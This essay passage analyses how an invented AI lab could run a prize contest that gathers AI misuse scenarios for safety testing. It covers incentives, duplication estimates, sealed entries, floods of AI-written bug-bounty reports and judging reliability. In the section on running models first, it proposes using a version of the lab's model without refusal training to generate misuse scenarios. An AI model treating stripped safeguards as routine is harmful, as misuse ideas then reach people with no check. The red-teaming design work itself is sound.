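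With more than three contestants, a fixed prize produces some variety, though less than the buyer would like. Four contestants on this line can settle in pairs, two at 1/4 and two at 3/4, so half of them add nothing. Their average miss is 1/8, while four evenly spaced contestants would reduce it to 1/16. Much heavier clustering, such as 210 people on one theme, requires entrants to share a strong belief about what the panel wants, as in the persuasion example, or simply to have the same ideas.

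Letina and Schmutzler also point out that contestants who disagree about which approach is promising will spread out even under a fixed prize. This is another reason to recruit nurses and customs officers, who are unlikely to share a programmer's view of which dangers are serious. In the model, adding a second prize leads to more duplication than offering a single one. The invented lab's smaller prizes should avoid that problem, since each is for a different category.

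### Paying more for a large lead

In this model, the buyer does best with what Letina and Schmutzler call a bonus tournament. The buyer announces a low price and a high price. Once everyone has seen both results, each contestant asks for one of the two prices, and the buyer takes the offer with the higher quality minus price. A contestant can therefore get the high price only by beating the rival's quality by at least the difference between the prices.

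Suppose one point on the quality scale above is worth one unit of money, the low price is 0 and the high price is 4. With Ann at 1/4 and Ben at 3/4, Ann leads by 4 points whenever the best point is at or below 1/4, and by less otherwise, so she earns the high price a quarter of the time. If she moves inwards to 0.3, her lead never exceeds 3.6 points, so she never earns the high price. If she moves outwards to 0.2, she earns it only when the best point is at or below 0.225. Her best choice is to stay at 1/4, where the buyer wants her.

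The buyer pays 4 half the time, or 2 on average, for one extra point of quality, but has to cover the cost of the contestants' work anyway. If the work costs each contestant 1, the payments only just cover it. If it costs less, the buyer does better to lower the high price and accept less variety.

The bonus tournament works only if both contestants and the buyer can see how good the two results are, because otherwise nobody would know which price to ask for. They don't need to be able to prove it to a court, since the buyer has its own interest in taking the better offer. The US Air Force has made quality visible in this way by flying rival prototypes against each other, but Letina and Schmutzler knew of no contest that used such a bonus.

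It is safer to reward an entry for differing in subject from the others than to pay a bonus when the winner beats the runner-up by two points on the judges' scores. An outsider can check whether the subjects differ, and the category prizes roughly reward this. Misuse scenarios can't be put through a practical test, so the bonus would depend on the judges' scores, where a two-point lead would often mean little. With the Gumbel noise assumed earlier and m at 1 point, the best of 300 entries leads by at least two points about 14% of the time, even if all the entrants are equally able and work equally hard. The lab could also avoid paying the bonus by giving the runner-up a slightly higher score.

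### How much duplication to expect

In *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich (2011) measured repetition in 1,368 ideas for products and businesses. Students on five courses had worked alone to produce them, usually five each. Paid raters grouped the ideas that seemed similar and marked any that were essentially identical. Under the strictest test, two ideas counted as the same only if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had marked them as identical.

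By that test there was little repetition. In four of the sets, which had 232 to 290 ideas each, the number of different ideas was 93% to 96% of the total. In the fifth, which had 311 ideas for classroom technology and the narrowest brief, it was 87%. When only half the raters had to agree that ideas were the same, the figures fell to between 69% and 87%.

Themes repeated far more than ideas did. When ideas were grouped by general category, such as travel, each set contained only 62 to 98 groups, fewer than in randomly shuffled data. In each of two classes that had the same brief a year apart, about 5% of the ideas were about bathrooms and 10% to 15% were about food and drink. The students were doing coursework, not competing for $25,000, so this is good evidence that people converge even without a prize.

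OpenAI's 70% is the share of entries on one theme, so it doesn't measure how many described the same scenario. Two hundred entries on persuasion might contain 20 distinct scenarios or 150. An open contest may well produce more repetition than these courses did, because the students had training in generating ideas and most of OpenAI's entrants presumably had none.

To count duplicates, an organiser has to decide what makes two entries the same. A lab can treat two entries as the same scenario if one test would cover both, so schemes that differ only in the city or the victim's job count as one. Kornish and Ulrich needed 40 to 50 raters for each set of ideas, because people lose track when they sort more than about 85 at a time. A lab can't show its entries to that many strangers, but its two first-stage readers can do the sorting instead. For each form, they write down the step that AI makes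 easier and the main damage, then compare only the forms that match on both.

### The chance that the next entry is new

Once the readers have grouped the entries, the lab can estimate the chance that the next one will contain a new scenario. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of scenarios that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number of entries. If 60 scenarios have appeared exactly once among 300 entries, the chance that entry 301 contains a new one is about 60/300, or 20%.

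Suppose a contest has 300 entries, 60 of which describe a scenario that appears in no other entry. Each of those 60 would have been new had it arrived last. If every entry was equally likely to arrive last, the chance that the last one was new is 60 in 300, and the chance for the next one is nearly the same. For the strict groups in Kornish and Ulrich's data, the same calculation gives an estimate of 90% for web products and 68% for classroom technology.

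At 20%, more entries are still well worth reading. Two people spend a total of four minutes on each first-stage form, so finding a scenario that nobody else has sent takes about 20 minutes of reading. Some of these scenarios will be on the known-scenario list, though. If 24 of the 60 are, the chance that the next entry is new to both the contest and the lab is 36/300, or 12%. Others will be unique only because they are absurd, so the readers should leave entries that fail the first stage out of the count.

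The estimate applies to more entrants of the same kind, so a lab can calculate it separately for each source of entrants to decide where to recruit. Suppose 150 entrants came from AI websites and 150 from trade magazines and unions, and that 15 of the 60 unique scenarios came from the first group and 45 from the second. Another entrant from an AI website then has a 10% chance of submitting something new, compared with 30% for another entrant from a trade magazine or union. The lab can calculate this halfway through the entry period, while it can still change where it advertises.

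Kornish and Ulrich used a related method to estimate how many ideas there were to find. If T different ideas exist and each is equally likely to come up, N entries should contain about

u = T (1 − e^(−N/T))

different ones. They estimated that there were about 1,100 ideas for classroom technology and over 2,000 for each of the broader briefs. If the lab's 300 entries contain 150 different scenarios, the formula puts T at about 188, which leaves 38 to find. Finding half of those would take about 130 more entries. The estimate is probably too low, because some scenarios come to mind much more readily than others, and the rare ones are the ones still missing. The Good-Turing estimate does not need the assumption that all are equally likely.

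### What entrants see of one another's work

Many contests display each entry as it arrives. Of the 557,207 contests that the design platform 99designs listed in March 2020, 78% let entrants see rivals' work. Experiments suggest that people have fewer good ideas of their own after seeing others' work, although organisers hope they will build on it.

On Atizo, a European platform where companies ask the public for ideas, researchers randomly assigned 540 entrants to see either two or ten earlier ideas. The companies then rated the entries without knowing how many ideas each entrant had seen. On a seven-point scale, the average originality of an entrant's best idea was 2.63 among those shown two ideas and 2.38 among those shown ten. Both groups had been told to expect the same chance of a prize, so the difference was not caused by entrants who saw more ideas expecting worse odds.

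A second experiment, in which 400 Americans thought of unusual uses for a brick, helps explain this. When the researchers presented earlier ideas as competitors, the best ideas from people who saw 50 of them were less innovative than those from people who saw five (2.82 out of 5, compared with 3.05). When they presented the ideas as examples, the number shown made no significant difference. Copying was rare (34 of 1,794 ideas), but people who had seen many rival ideas reported feeling less free to express their own.

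The wording of the rules also mattered. In another brick experiment, with 984 people, some read that they could not write as freely as they liked because copying was forbidden. In this group, seeing 50 rival ideas instead of five lowered the average best score from 2.76 to 2.51. Others read that copying was forbidden but that they could otherwise write as freely as they liked, and the same increase in rival ideas raised their score from 2.68 to 2.79. A lab that excludes some themes should therefore add that everything else is open. None of these experiments compared seeing a few ideas with seeing none, so they support sealed entries only indirectly.

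Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested the timing of disclosure. They ran a two-week TopCoder contest on a computational biology problem. About 700 people signed up, according to *Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation* (2014), Joho the Blog's notes on a talk by Lakhani. The organisers matched them by skill and assigned them at random to three disclosure rules, and a computer scored the submissions.

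When the programmers could see others' work only at the end, more of them took part, worked harder and tried a wider range of approaches, but they spent much of that effort on weak ones. When they could see it during the contest, they tried fewer approaches, and their scores rose smoothly and bunched near the maximum. The Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises the experiment, suggests disclosing work during the contest when a workable solution already exists and at the end when none does. A lab looking for dangers it has missed is closer to the second situation. It also has no automatic score that entrants could use to judge which of the visible ideas are worth improving.

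Ratings also narrow people's work by encouraging them to repeat themselves. In *Creativity Under Fire*, Gross (2018) studied 122 logo contests, which on average drew 96 designs from 33 designers for a $250 prize. Sponsors could give designs one to five stars during the contest, and Gross measured the designs' similarity with image-comparison software. Designers with a top rating and no top-rated rival made new designs more than twice as similar to their earlier work as designers with only low ratings did. Designers tended to follow their first five-star design with a near-copy.

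Competing against a top-rated rival reversed at least half of this effect, because a small variation on a good design was no longer enough to win. Strong designers were most original when they faced one rival of about the same quality. When they faced many strong rivals, they tended to stop submitting. Designers could see rivals' designs but not how each one was rated, and Gross found no sign that they imitated the best-rated work. If a leaderboard were linked to visible entries, entrants could see which work to imitate.

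### Sealed entries and no leaderboard

The invented lab keeps all entries sealed until it announces the results, and gives no scores during the first stage. An entrant could still post an idea online to claim it or to discourage others from submitting it, so the rules disqualify anyone who publishes an entry before the results. The rules can't stop friends from sharing ideas, but a few friends doing so makes little difference in a field of 300.

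When entries are sealed, nobody can improve a stranger's half-good idea, and 20 people may work on the same scenario without knowing it. The short first-stage form limits this wasted work to a few hours per person. Finalists don't get scores, but they do get the readers' comments, because by then the lab wants them to improve one idea instead of looking for another.

A lab that repeats its contest also has to consider what entrants saw in the previous one. ESMT Berlin's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* describes research in which contact among outside contributors directed their attention towards existing ideas. It suggests limiting that contact and making selected ideas less visible, so that contributors do not write what they think the company wants. Even a list of winning titles could draw entrants in the next contest towards the same ideas.

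The lab's own staff can read every entry, and an engineer who reads 300 scenarios may think of one that nobody submitted. Evaluating other people's ideas can make the evaluators more innovative, according to KLU's *Why the ideas of others may be your secret innovation engine*, though that evidence comes from people working inside organisations, not from rivals for a prize.

### Quotas by category

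The category prizes can influence what people write only if entrants know the categories. The lab could name seven types of damage in the brief: health, money, transport, energy and water, communications, private information, and anything else. Suppose 150 of the 300 entries concern money and each of the other categories gets 25. A $20,000 prize in each category would be worth an average of $133 per entry about money and $800 per entry in any other category. People who expect money to be popular would have a reason to choose another subject.

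The obvious way to game this is to relabel an entry, for example by calling a fraud a health scenario because the victims are hospital patients. The readers should therefore assign the category themselves, based on the main damage.

Increasing variety reduces quality somewhat. By the earlier formula, the best of 25 entries will be about 1.8 points worse than the best of 150, even if all the entrants are equally good. The minimum score for a prize limits this loss.

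A quota on places in the second stage would do more harm. If no category could have more than 15 of the 60 places, one in ten of the money entries would get through, compared with three in ten of the others. The readers would also have to rank 150 summaries, which are too short to rank. It is better for the lab to limit near-copies by inviting only the two summaries that best explain a given scenario.

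### Scores that fall with the number of similar entries

An organiser can also deduct points from entries that describe the same scenario. If k entries do, a natural deduction from each is m ln k, because the best of k attempts has that advantage over a single attempt in Terwiesch and Xu's model. With m at 1 point, an entry loses 0.7 points if one other person sent the same scenario and 3.0 points if 19 others did. If the entries are otherwise equally good, every scenario then has the same chance of producing the winner, however many people sent it.

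This rule makes sabotage possible. Someone who knows a rival's idea can lower the rival's score by 1.6 points by asking four friends to submit copies of it. Sealed entries and identity checks make that harder. An entrant can also disguise a common idea by adding an odd detail, such as an unusual victim. Readers will catch most of these disguised entries if they compare the step that AI makes easier instead of the setting.

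Even without cheating, an entrant with a good scenario can lose because strangers happened to submit similar ones. Unique ideas also aren't necessarily better. When Kornish and Ulrich compared the students' ratings of each idea with the size of its group, ideas in larger groups scored significantly higher in five of ten tests and significantly lower in none. Their raters judged how attractive a product was, and students who share a need will both propose a product for it and like it. Common ideas are worth less to a lab looking for missing scenarios than they are in product design, but the result is still a reason not to pay for rarity alone.

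The invented lab uses a milder rule. Judges score each entry on its own. The best entry in each group of near-copies keeps its full score, and the rest of the group cannot win. An entrant then loses out to a near-copy only if it is better, and nobody has a reason to make a sensible scenario stranger. However, one person gets the whole prize for an idea that several people had. If the judges can't decide which of the top two entries is better, those two entrants should share the prize.

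### Closing crowded themes between rounds

The organiser can also accept entries in two rounds and close the crowded themes after the first. Suppose 150 people enter the first round and 105 of them choose the same theme, leaving 45 entries on other themes. A second round with the same split would bring the total on other themes to 90. If the organiser closes the crowded theme, and half of the 105 people who would have chosen it give up while the rest write about something else, that total would be about 142.

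A crowded theme may still be producing new scenarios, so the lab shouldn't close one because of its size alone. It should make the Good-Turing estimate for each theme separately. If only four scenarios appear exactly once among 80 entries on fraud, the next fraud entry has a 5% chance of being new, and the theme can close. If 30 scenarios appear exactly once, the chance is 38% and the theme should stay open.

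Entrants who know that a theme closes after a certain number of entries may rush weak entries on popular themes into the first round. Others may wait to see which themes close, so they can tell where there is less competition. Someone who enters a good fraud scenario could even try to close the theme to others by also submitting copies of familiar fraud scenarios. The limit of two entries per verified person makes this difficult, and the lab can avoid the rush by not announcing in advance how many entries will close a theme.

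The rule also shuts out someone like a fraud investigator who hears about the contest in its last week. The lab can make a narrow exception by accepting an entry on a closed theme if its author explains in a sentence how it differs from the usual ones. Most entries submitted this way will be less original than their authors think, but reading 30 extra forms takes only two hours of staff time.

When organisers announce closed themes, entrants learn something about what others have written. A short list of broad themes should do little harm, since written warnings about stale ideas helped in the car-tyre experiment. The announcement should name only the themes and invite people to write about anything else. The invented lab therefore opens its first stage for six weeks, reviews the entries after three weeks, and closes at most two themes.

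### When the crowded theme is a real danger

If 80 people independently think of the same misuse, some criminals probably will too. This is weak evidence, since entrants are not criminals and, as Schneier noticed, people overestimate risks in the news. Still, an attack that many amateurs can imagine needs no rare insight. The lab may also have listed it as a known scenario years ago and never built a test for it.

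The readers should count the entries in each crowded group before setting them aside, and send the two or three clearest to the staff responsible for known risks. Those staff can check whether the lab has a test, whether it covers the variants that entrants described, and whether anyone has run it on the current model. If a test is missing, the lab should build one, even though the idea won't win a prize.

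## Dealing with entries written by AI

A language model can fill in the invented lab's first-stage form in seconds, which changes several earlier estimates. The limit of about 313 entrants, for example, was based on each entrant spending eight hours on the rules and the form. If an entrant needs only five minutes to paste the brief into a chatbot and copy out the answer, the limit rises to about 30,000. Reading that many forms would take 2,000 hours of staff time.

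Good writing also used to suggest that an entrant knew the subject. Someone who explained clearly how a pharmacy checks prescriptions had probably worked in one or at least researched the process. A model can now write the same explanation for someone who has done neither.

Most of the extra entries will add little, because they come from the same few models. Suppose a contest has 300 entries written by people and receives another 2,700 written by AI, which contain only 100 different scenarios. By the earlier formula, those 100 scenarios would improve the best entry by 0.29 points, compared with 2.3 points for 2,700 independent attempts, and the lab would still spend 180 hours reading the forms.

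### How varied AI ideas are

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared product ideas from GPT-4, a model from 2023, with ideas from students on a design course. Each idea was for a product that college students could buy for under $50, and potential customers rated how likely they were to buy it. The AI ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to be in the top 10%. Raters found them slightly less novel, and they were more similar to one another.

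When AI rewrote the students' ideas in its own style, customers were no keener to buy the products. That is only mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that polish alone will win prizes, because customers know whether they want a product, while a judge reading about an attack on a hospital depends much more on the text.

Terwiesch and colleagues also looked for ways to make AI ideas more varied. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, but still less varied than people's. Pooling ideas from several companies' models increased variety, and so did giving the model random personas or design constraints. As the number of AI ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, they covered more of the range, almost as much as people's ideas did. Some areas that people had explored remained hard for AI to reach.

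*IDEAFix* (2026) gives weaker support for pooling ideas from different providers' models. Better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models still converged, mostly on digital and technological products. The two results are compatible if a second company's model adds some variety, but less than a second person would.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, offer two reasons why a model's ideas vary less than a crowd's. People in a crowd know different things, as a birdwatcher and a software engineer do, so they start from many places, while a model starts every session from the same blend of what millions of people wrote. The model also fixates on its early ideas, as the students drawing creatures did. If its first fitness product tracks the user's progress, later ones tend to as well.

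Deng and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for ten fitness product ideas each. Telling the model to answer as an ordinary person made its ideas differ more between sessions but repeat more within each one. Asking it first for short titles, then to revise them to be more different, and then for full ideas reduced the repetition. With both instructions, the model's ideas were more varied than people's. Deng and colleagues repeated the study with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to check that the conclusions did not depend on one model.

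They also criticise the usual way of measuring variety, in which software scores how similar two texts are. Two people's ideas about eating more fruit scored only 0.37 because the wording differed. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71 because the model had described both with the same stock features. Earlier studies may therefore have exaggerated how alike AI ideas are.

Those earlier studies used ChatGPT or GPT-4. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI help improved individual writers' stories but made the stories more alike. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found a similar loss of variety in brainstorming. Boussioux and colleagues (2024) came closest to a real contest. They compared people's entries in a competition for circular-economy businesses with solutions that an AI wrote under human guidance. The AI solutions scored higher on strategic viability but lower on novelty,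 which matters more to a lab that wants new scenarios.

None of this research covers the strongest models of late 2026, so a lab shouldn't assume that those models' ideas are dull or alike. The finding more likely to hold for newer models is that the variety of ideas depends on how people use a model. Someone who wants a quick chance at $100,000 will probably paste in the brief and submit whatever the model returns.

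### Floods of reports in bug bounties

Bug bounties had this problem first, and one of the fullest public records of it comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet with an estimated 30 billion installations. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of the reports curl had received that year were "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written text. Only about 5% described real vulnerabilities, compared with over 15% in earlier years. curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026. By then, according to Stenberg, it had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in almost seven years.

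The number of reports fell at first, then rose again, and their quality was much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. Almost all involved AI, yet the share that proved real was back to 15% or 16%. He also noticed duplicate reports that were more detailed than people would have written. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as during the entire bounty.

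The good reports were harder to cope with than the bad ones because the maintainers had to fix the flaws they described. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July, which Stenberg (2026) called possibly their best decision in a long while. In October they moved minor flaws to a public tracker so that outsiders could help, but a lab can't do the same with misuse scenarios.

In November, an AI scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five and treated 36 as ordinary bugs. Three of the others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Stenberg complains that AI reports are far too long and often depend on combinations of settings that nobody would use. AI-written scenarios may fail similarly by stringing together steps that are each possible but that no real attacker would combine.

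On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its open-source bounty until 2027. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Poireault (2026) in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Google had already complained about hallucinated bugs in March, as Keverenge (2026) noted in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

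Google's programme paid between $100 and $31,337 for a flaw, while curl had stopped paying. This suggests that money attracts careless reports, as Stenberg suspected when he ended curl's bounty. The evidence is mixed, though, because Ruby and Rails also paid bounties and saw no meaningful rise in reports in the year before curl stopped paying. A lab offering $100,000 should still prepare for Google's experience.

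The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid out over $1.5 million since 2012, paused for another reason. HackerOne, the company behind it, said AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them. The fund's payouts had been 80% for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. For a lab, building a test is the equivalent of fixing a flaw.

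### What a shortlist does in theory

*When Everyone Can Submit*, the source of the earlier advice to shortlist two people, is a response to the same change. Participation in contests on Kaggle and the freelance marketplace Freelancer rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and organisers can't review everything they receive. In the paper's model, the organiser ranks entrants by ability before anyone does any work, admits the best s, and announces the ability of the strongest person it turned away. Each finalist then chooses how well to perform, and the best performance wins. A performance of e costs a finalist of ability x an amount e/x.

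When the field is very large, all the finalists are close to the highest possible ability, X, and they know it from the announced cut-off. Consider a finalist who is stronger than a fraction u of the people above the cut-off. She beats all s − 1 rivals with probability u^(s−1). Because the finalists are almost equally able, competition drives up the cost of her work until it nearly equals the value of that chance. If the prize is 1, she performs at about X u^(s−1). Averaging this over the strongest of s finalists gives an expected best performance of

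X s / (2s − 1)

The best performance is 0.67X with two finalists, 0.53X with ten and 0.50X with no shortlist, so cutting the field to two raises it by a third. With the invented lab's 60 finalists, it would be 0.504X, less than 1% higher than with no shortlist. Total performance stays the same regardless of the shortlist's length, but with a shorter list, more of it comes from the strongest people.

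In simulations, limiting the contest to two finalists still worked better than an open field when the organiser misjudged ability quite badly. But the theory assumes that costs rise in proportion to performance, and a longer shortlist is better in some contests with a finite number of entrants.

A lab has a stronger reason to keep its 60 finalists. The model leaves out luck, so its organiser loses nothing by dismissing people of lower ability. In a scenario contest, luck matters a great deal, and a summary written by AI is weak evidence of the entrant's ability. If the lab picked two of the 60 finalists more or less at random, the loss would be 3.4 points under the earlier formula.

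The model supports offering a large first prize, which the lab already does, and telling finalists how many people they beat. In the model, paying the last-placed finalist anything makes everybody work less. The lab pays every finalist $500 so that they will admit when a scenario fails, but a guaranteed $500 is also an obvious target for people who submit AI-written forms.

### Bans, caps, deposits and interviews

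A ban on AI would be hard to enforce and would exclude entries the lab wants. Suppose half of 300 entries are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would remove 135 AI-written entries and about eight human-written ones, quite possibly from people who write unusually formally. Many honest entrants will also use a model to translate their entry or tidy their English. More importantly, a scenario that a model thought of can be just as dangerous. For the same reason, Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports.

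The lab can ask entrants how they used AI, on the separate page where they give their occupation. Few will answer honestly if they think it will count against them, so the form should say that the judges won't see the answer. The lab can then work out how often each way of using AI led to a new scenario.

Entry caps are easy to run and fairly effective, provided the lab checks identities. Since June 2026, Apple has limited how many reports each researcher can have open, according to *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026). Seven people at the security company Bynario had used ChatGPT to find over 50 possible flaws in macOS in three weeks. The cap at first stopped them from reporting a serious one, which Apple later fixed. Apple told the Financial Times that researchers could easily ask for a higher limit, 9to5Mac reported. The invented lab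 could likewise let someone who has used both entries request a third by giving a one-sentence reason.

Some programmes rely on reputation instead. The software project Node.js began to require a minimum score, based on a researcher's past reports, after it received over 30 reports in a month. It at first let newcomers submit a limited number of reports, but later barred them from the form and told them to contact the team through a chat group (*New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, 2026). A scenario contest with this rule would turn away most of the nurses and customs officers it had tried to recruit.

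Word limits help because writers can now produce long entries without effort, but long entries still take time to read. Apple asks researchers to avoid long AI-written descriptions. Google now prefers short reports that contain only what it needs to reproduce and route the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. A scenario doesn't come with proof that judges can reproduce, but the first-stage form at least keeps each entry to about 300 words.

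A refundable deposit would discourage careless entries. If the lab took $20 and returned it to anyone who passed the first stage, someone with a 5% chance of passing would expect to lose $19. Five minutes' work at $50 an hour costs about $4, so entering would cost about $23 in total. In the earlier model, entrants spend half the value of the $250,000 fund on improving their entries, which leaves $125,000 to cover the cost of entering. The limit on entrants therefore falls from 30,000 to about 5,400. But Stenberg decided against charging for reports because international payments and disputed charges create extra work, and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. A deposit also gives the lab a financial reason to reject entries. The lab would do better to introduce a deposit only if it proves necessary.

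A short interview is more useful, though only for finalists. Two staff members can talk to each of the 60 for 15 minutes, which takes 30 hours of staff time. They ask how the step that stops an attacker today works in practice, and what the attacker would do if it failed. Someone who knows hospitals can answer and will often add something not in the entry. The lab pays the $500 only after this conversation. It should allow interpreters and not mark people down for nerves. If a finalist can't explain a new and plausible scenario, the lab should still build a test for it.

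AI can also help with sorting. HackerOne has introduced AI tools to validate reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, but software can't test a scenario the way it can test a bug. The lab can use a model to group near-copies and find the closest match on the known-scenario list. People should read at least one entry from every group and a random tenth of the entries the software sets aside. If 3,000 forms arrive and the software sets aside 2,700, checking that tenth takes 18 hours.

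### Running the models first

None of these measures stops the lab from paying $20,000 for an idea it could have got from a chatbot. To prevent that, the lab can run the models itself before the contest opens, add their scenarios to the known-scenario list, and pay only for scenarios that are not on the list.

The invented lab uses four strong models from different companies, including its own. It runs 100 sessions on each and asks for ten completed forms per session, which gives 4,000 forms. In half the sessions it just pastes in the brief, as a hurried entrant would. In the other half it follows Deng and colleagues, giving the model a randomly chosen ordinary person to imitate and asking for titles before full scenarios. Some models will refuse the task, but the lab can run a version of its own model without refusal training.

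Suppose the 4,000 forms contain 500 different scenarios. The costs below assume staff time at $100 an hour and 3,000 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge) per form, at $30 per million tokens.

| Step | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write the prompts and choose the personas | 20 hours | $2,000 |
| Generate 4,000 forms | 12 million tokens | $360 |
| Check the software's grouping of near-copies | 10 hours | $1,000 |
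| Two people read 500 summaries | 33 hours | $3,300 |
| Total | | about $6,700 |

This is less than 3% of the prize fund. Even if the models cost ten times as much to run, the total would be only about $10,000.

The lab can use the Good-Turing estimate to decide when to stop. If 100 scenarios appear exactly once among the 2,000 forms from the plain sessions, the next such form has about a 5% chance of containing a new one. This figure is rough because ten ideas from one session are not independent. It is also roughly the chance that someone who pastes the brief into one of these models will get a scenario the lab doesn't have. With 300 entrants, that person's expected prize falls from $833 to about $42. That is still a good return on five minutes' work, so the lab also needs the cap and the identity checks.

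The brief should tell entrants, "We have run several AI models on this brief and added their scenarios to our list." The lab can name the models and give the number of forms, but should keep the forms private. It computes the hash only after adding the AI scenarios to its list.

A list with 500 extra scenarios could make it almost impossible to win. If one scenario says only that an attacker disrupts a hospital, a strict reader could use it to reject everything a nurse might send. The lab should therefore delete any scenario that doesn't say which step stops the attacker today and how AI gets past it. An entry counts as known only if it matches a scenario on the list on both points. Readers will also tend to see resemblances once they know what they are looking for, so two readers should separately compare each promising entry with the list, and someone outside the lab should settle disagreements.

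### What the models miss

A model can't provide facts that nobody has written down. For example, the staff of a particular kind of clinic may all know that they skip the same check on busy nights, though no website mentions it. Some of the areas that AI didn't cover in Terwiesch and colleagues' study may depend on this kind of unwritten knowledge, though the study was about products, not attacks.

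The study also found that AI produced especially varied ideas when it worked on needs that people had identified. Similarly, a nurse entering a scenario contest could point out the skipped check and ask a model what an attacker could do with it. Her entry may be better than what she or the model could produce alone, but a ban on AI would exclude it.

The baseline also goes out of date. If a stronger model appears while the contest is open, some entrants will use it to find scenarios that the older models missed. The lab can't add the new model's output to a list it has already fixed, so it may have to pay for a few of these scenarios. It can limit the loss by running the models in the last week before the contest opens.

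### When the models make a contest unnecessary

The models may produce more useful scenarios than a lab can test. If 60 of the 500 scenarios are new to its staff and worth testing, and the lab can build 15 tests a year, it already has four years' work. A contest would only add to the backlog, as better reports did at curl. The lab should spend the $250,000 on building tests and run a contest later, if at all.

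If the lab has spare capacity, it can find out cheaply whether people still add anything. Before announcing the contest, it pays $100 each to 100 people in the occupations it wants to recruit from to fill in the first-stage form. It promises to treat their forms as entries if the contest goes ahead, and keeps their scenarios off the known-scenario list.

Suppose four of the 100 forms describe plausible scenarios that neither the staff nor the models had produced. Three hundred similar entrants would produce about 12 such scenarios, at roughly $21,000 in prize money per scenario. A lab that thinks a new scenario is worth that much should go ahead with the contest, and the invented lab does. If none of the 100 forms contains anything new, the true rate is probably below 3%, which means fewer than nine new scenarios from 300 entrants. The lab could then cancel the contest and keep paying a few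 specialists to fill in forms.

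## Judging scenarios that cannot be tested

The invented lab hopes to find about 12 plausible new scenarios among its 300 entries, but its judges may never learn whether they picked the right ones. Nobody will try most of the attacks, and a lack of attacks is weak evidence that a scenario was worthless. Suppose a dangerous scenario has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and a worthless one has no chance. The dangerous one still has about a 90% chance of not happening within ten years. A judge who first gave a scenario a 50% chance of being dangerous should still give it about a 47% chance after ten years without an attack. If the lab has fixed the weakness in the meantime, the lack of attacks is even weaker evidence.

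### What weak judging costs

Suppose the true quality of entries follows a normal distribution, and the panel's scores have a correlation of r with it. On average, the top-scored entry will then be r times as far above the mean in true quality as the best entry. The best of 1,000 entries should be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If r is 0.5, the top-scored entry will be only 1.62 above it on average, and a perfect panel would do as well with 12 entries.

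A lab can't measure r because it never sees true quality. It can measure panel reliability, the degree to which another panel of the same kind would repeat the scores. If one judge's scores have a reliability of ρ, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges:

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.3, differences between entries account for 30% of the variation in one judge's scores, and the judge's errors account for the other 70%. Averaging five judges' scores divides the 70% by five, leaving 14%, so the reliability is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.14), or 0.68. The panel's correlation with true quality can be no higher than the square root of the reliability. The table applies this to 300 entries.

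| Judges per entry | Reliability | Highest possible r | Top-scored entry, in standard deviations above the mean | Entries a perfect panel would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.58 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.96 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 2.16 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 2.38 | 70 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.59 | 125 |

Going from two judges to five improves the winning entry by 0.42 standard deviations. Keeping two judges and doubling the number of entries from 300 to 600 improves it by only about 0.15. A lab that has already attracted 300 entries should therefore spend its next dollar on adding judges.

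These figures are upper limits, because judges can agree with one another and all be wrong, for example by overrating a frightening plot. But if a few scenarios are far better than the rest, judges should find them easier to spot than the bell curve implies.

Unreliable scores also exaggerate how good the winners are. If the average entry scores 4 and two judges give one entry 9, the best estimate of what a very large panel would give it is 4 + 0.46 × 5, or 6.3. The lab should account for this when deciding how much to spend on a test.

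### How far real panels agree

A reliability of 0.3 for one judge is a fair guess. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS secretly gave each of 882 papers to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of the papers. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.58, which implies a reliability of about 0.3 for a single reviewer if three people scored each paper. In a smaller NeurIPS experiment in 2014, with 166 papers, the correlation was 0.55 (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

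The committees disagreed most about which papers were best. One set of committees chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A contest with a single $100,000 prize depends on this kind of choice. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, the closest they came to judging harm. One set flagged 23 papers and the other 22, again with three in common.

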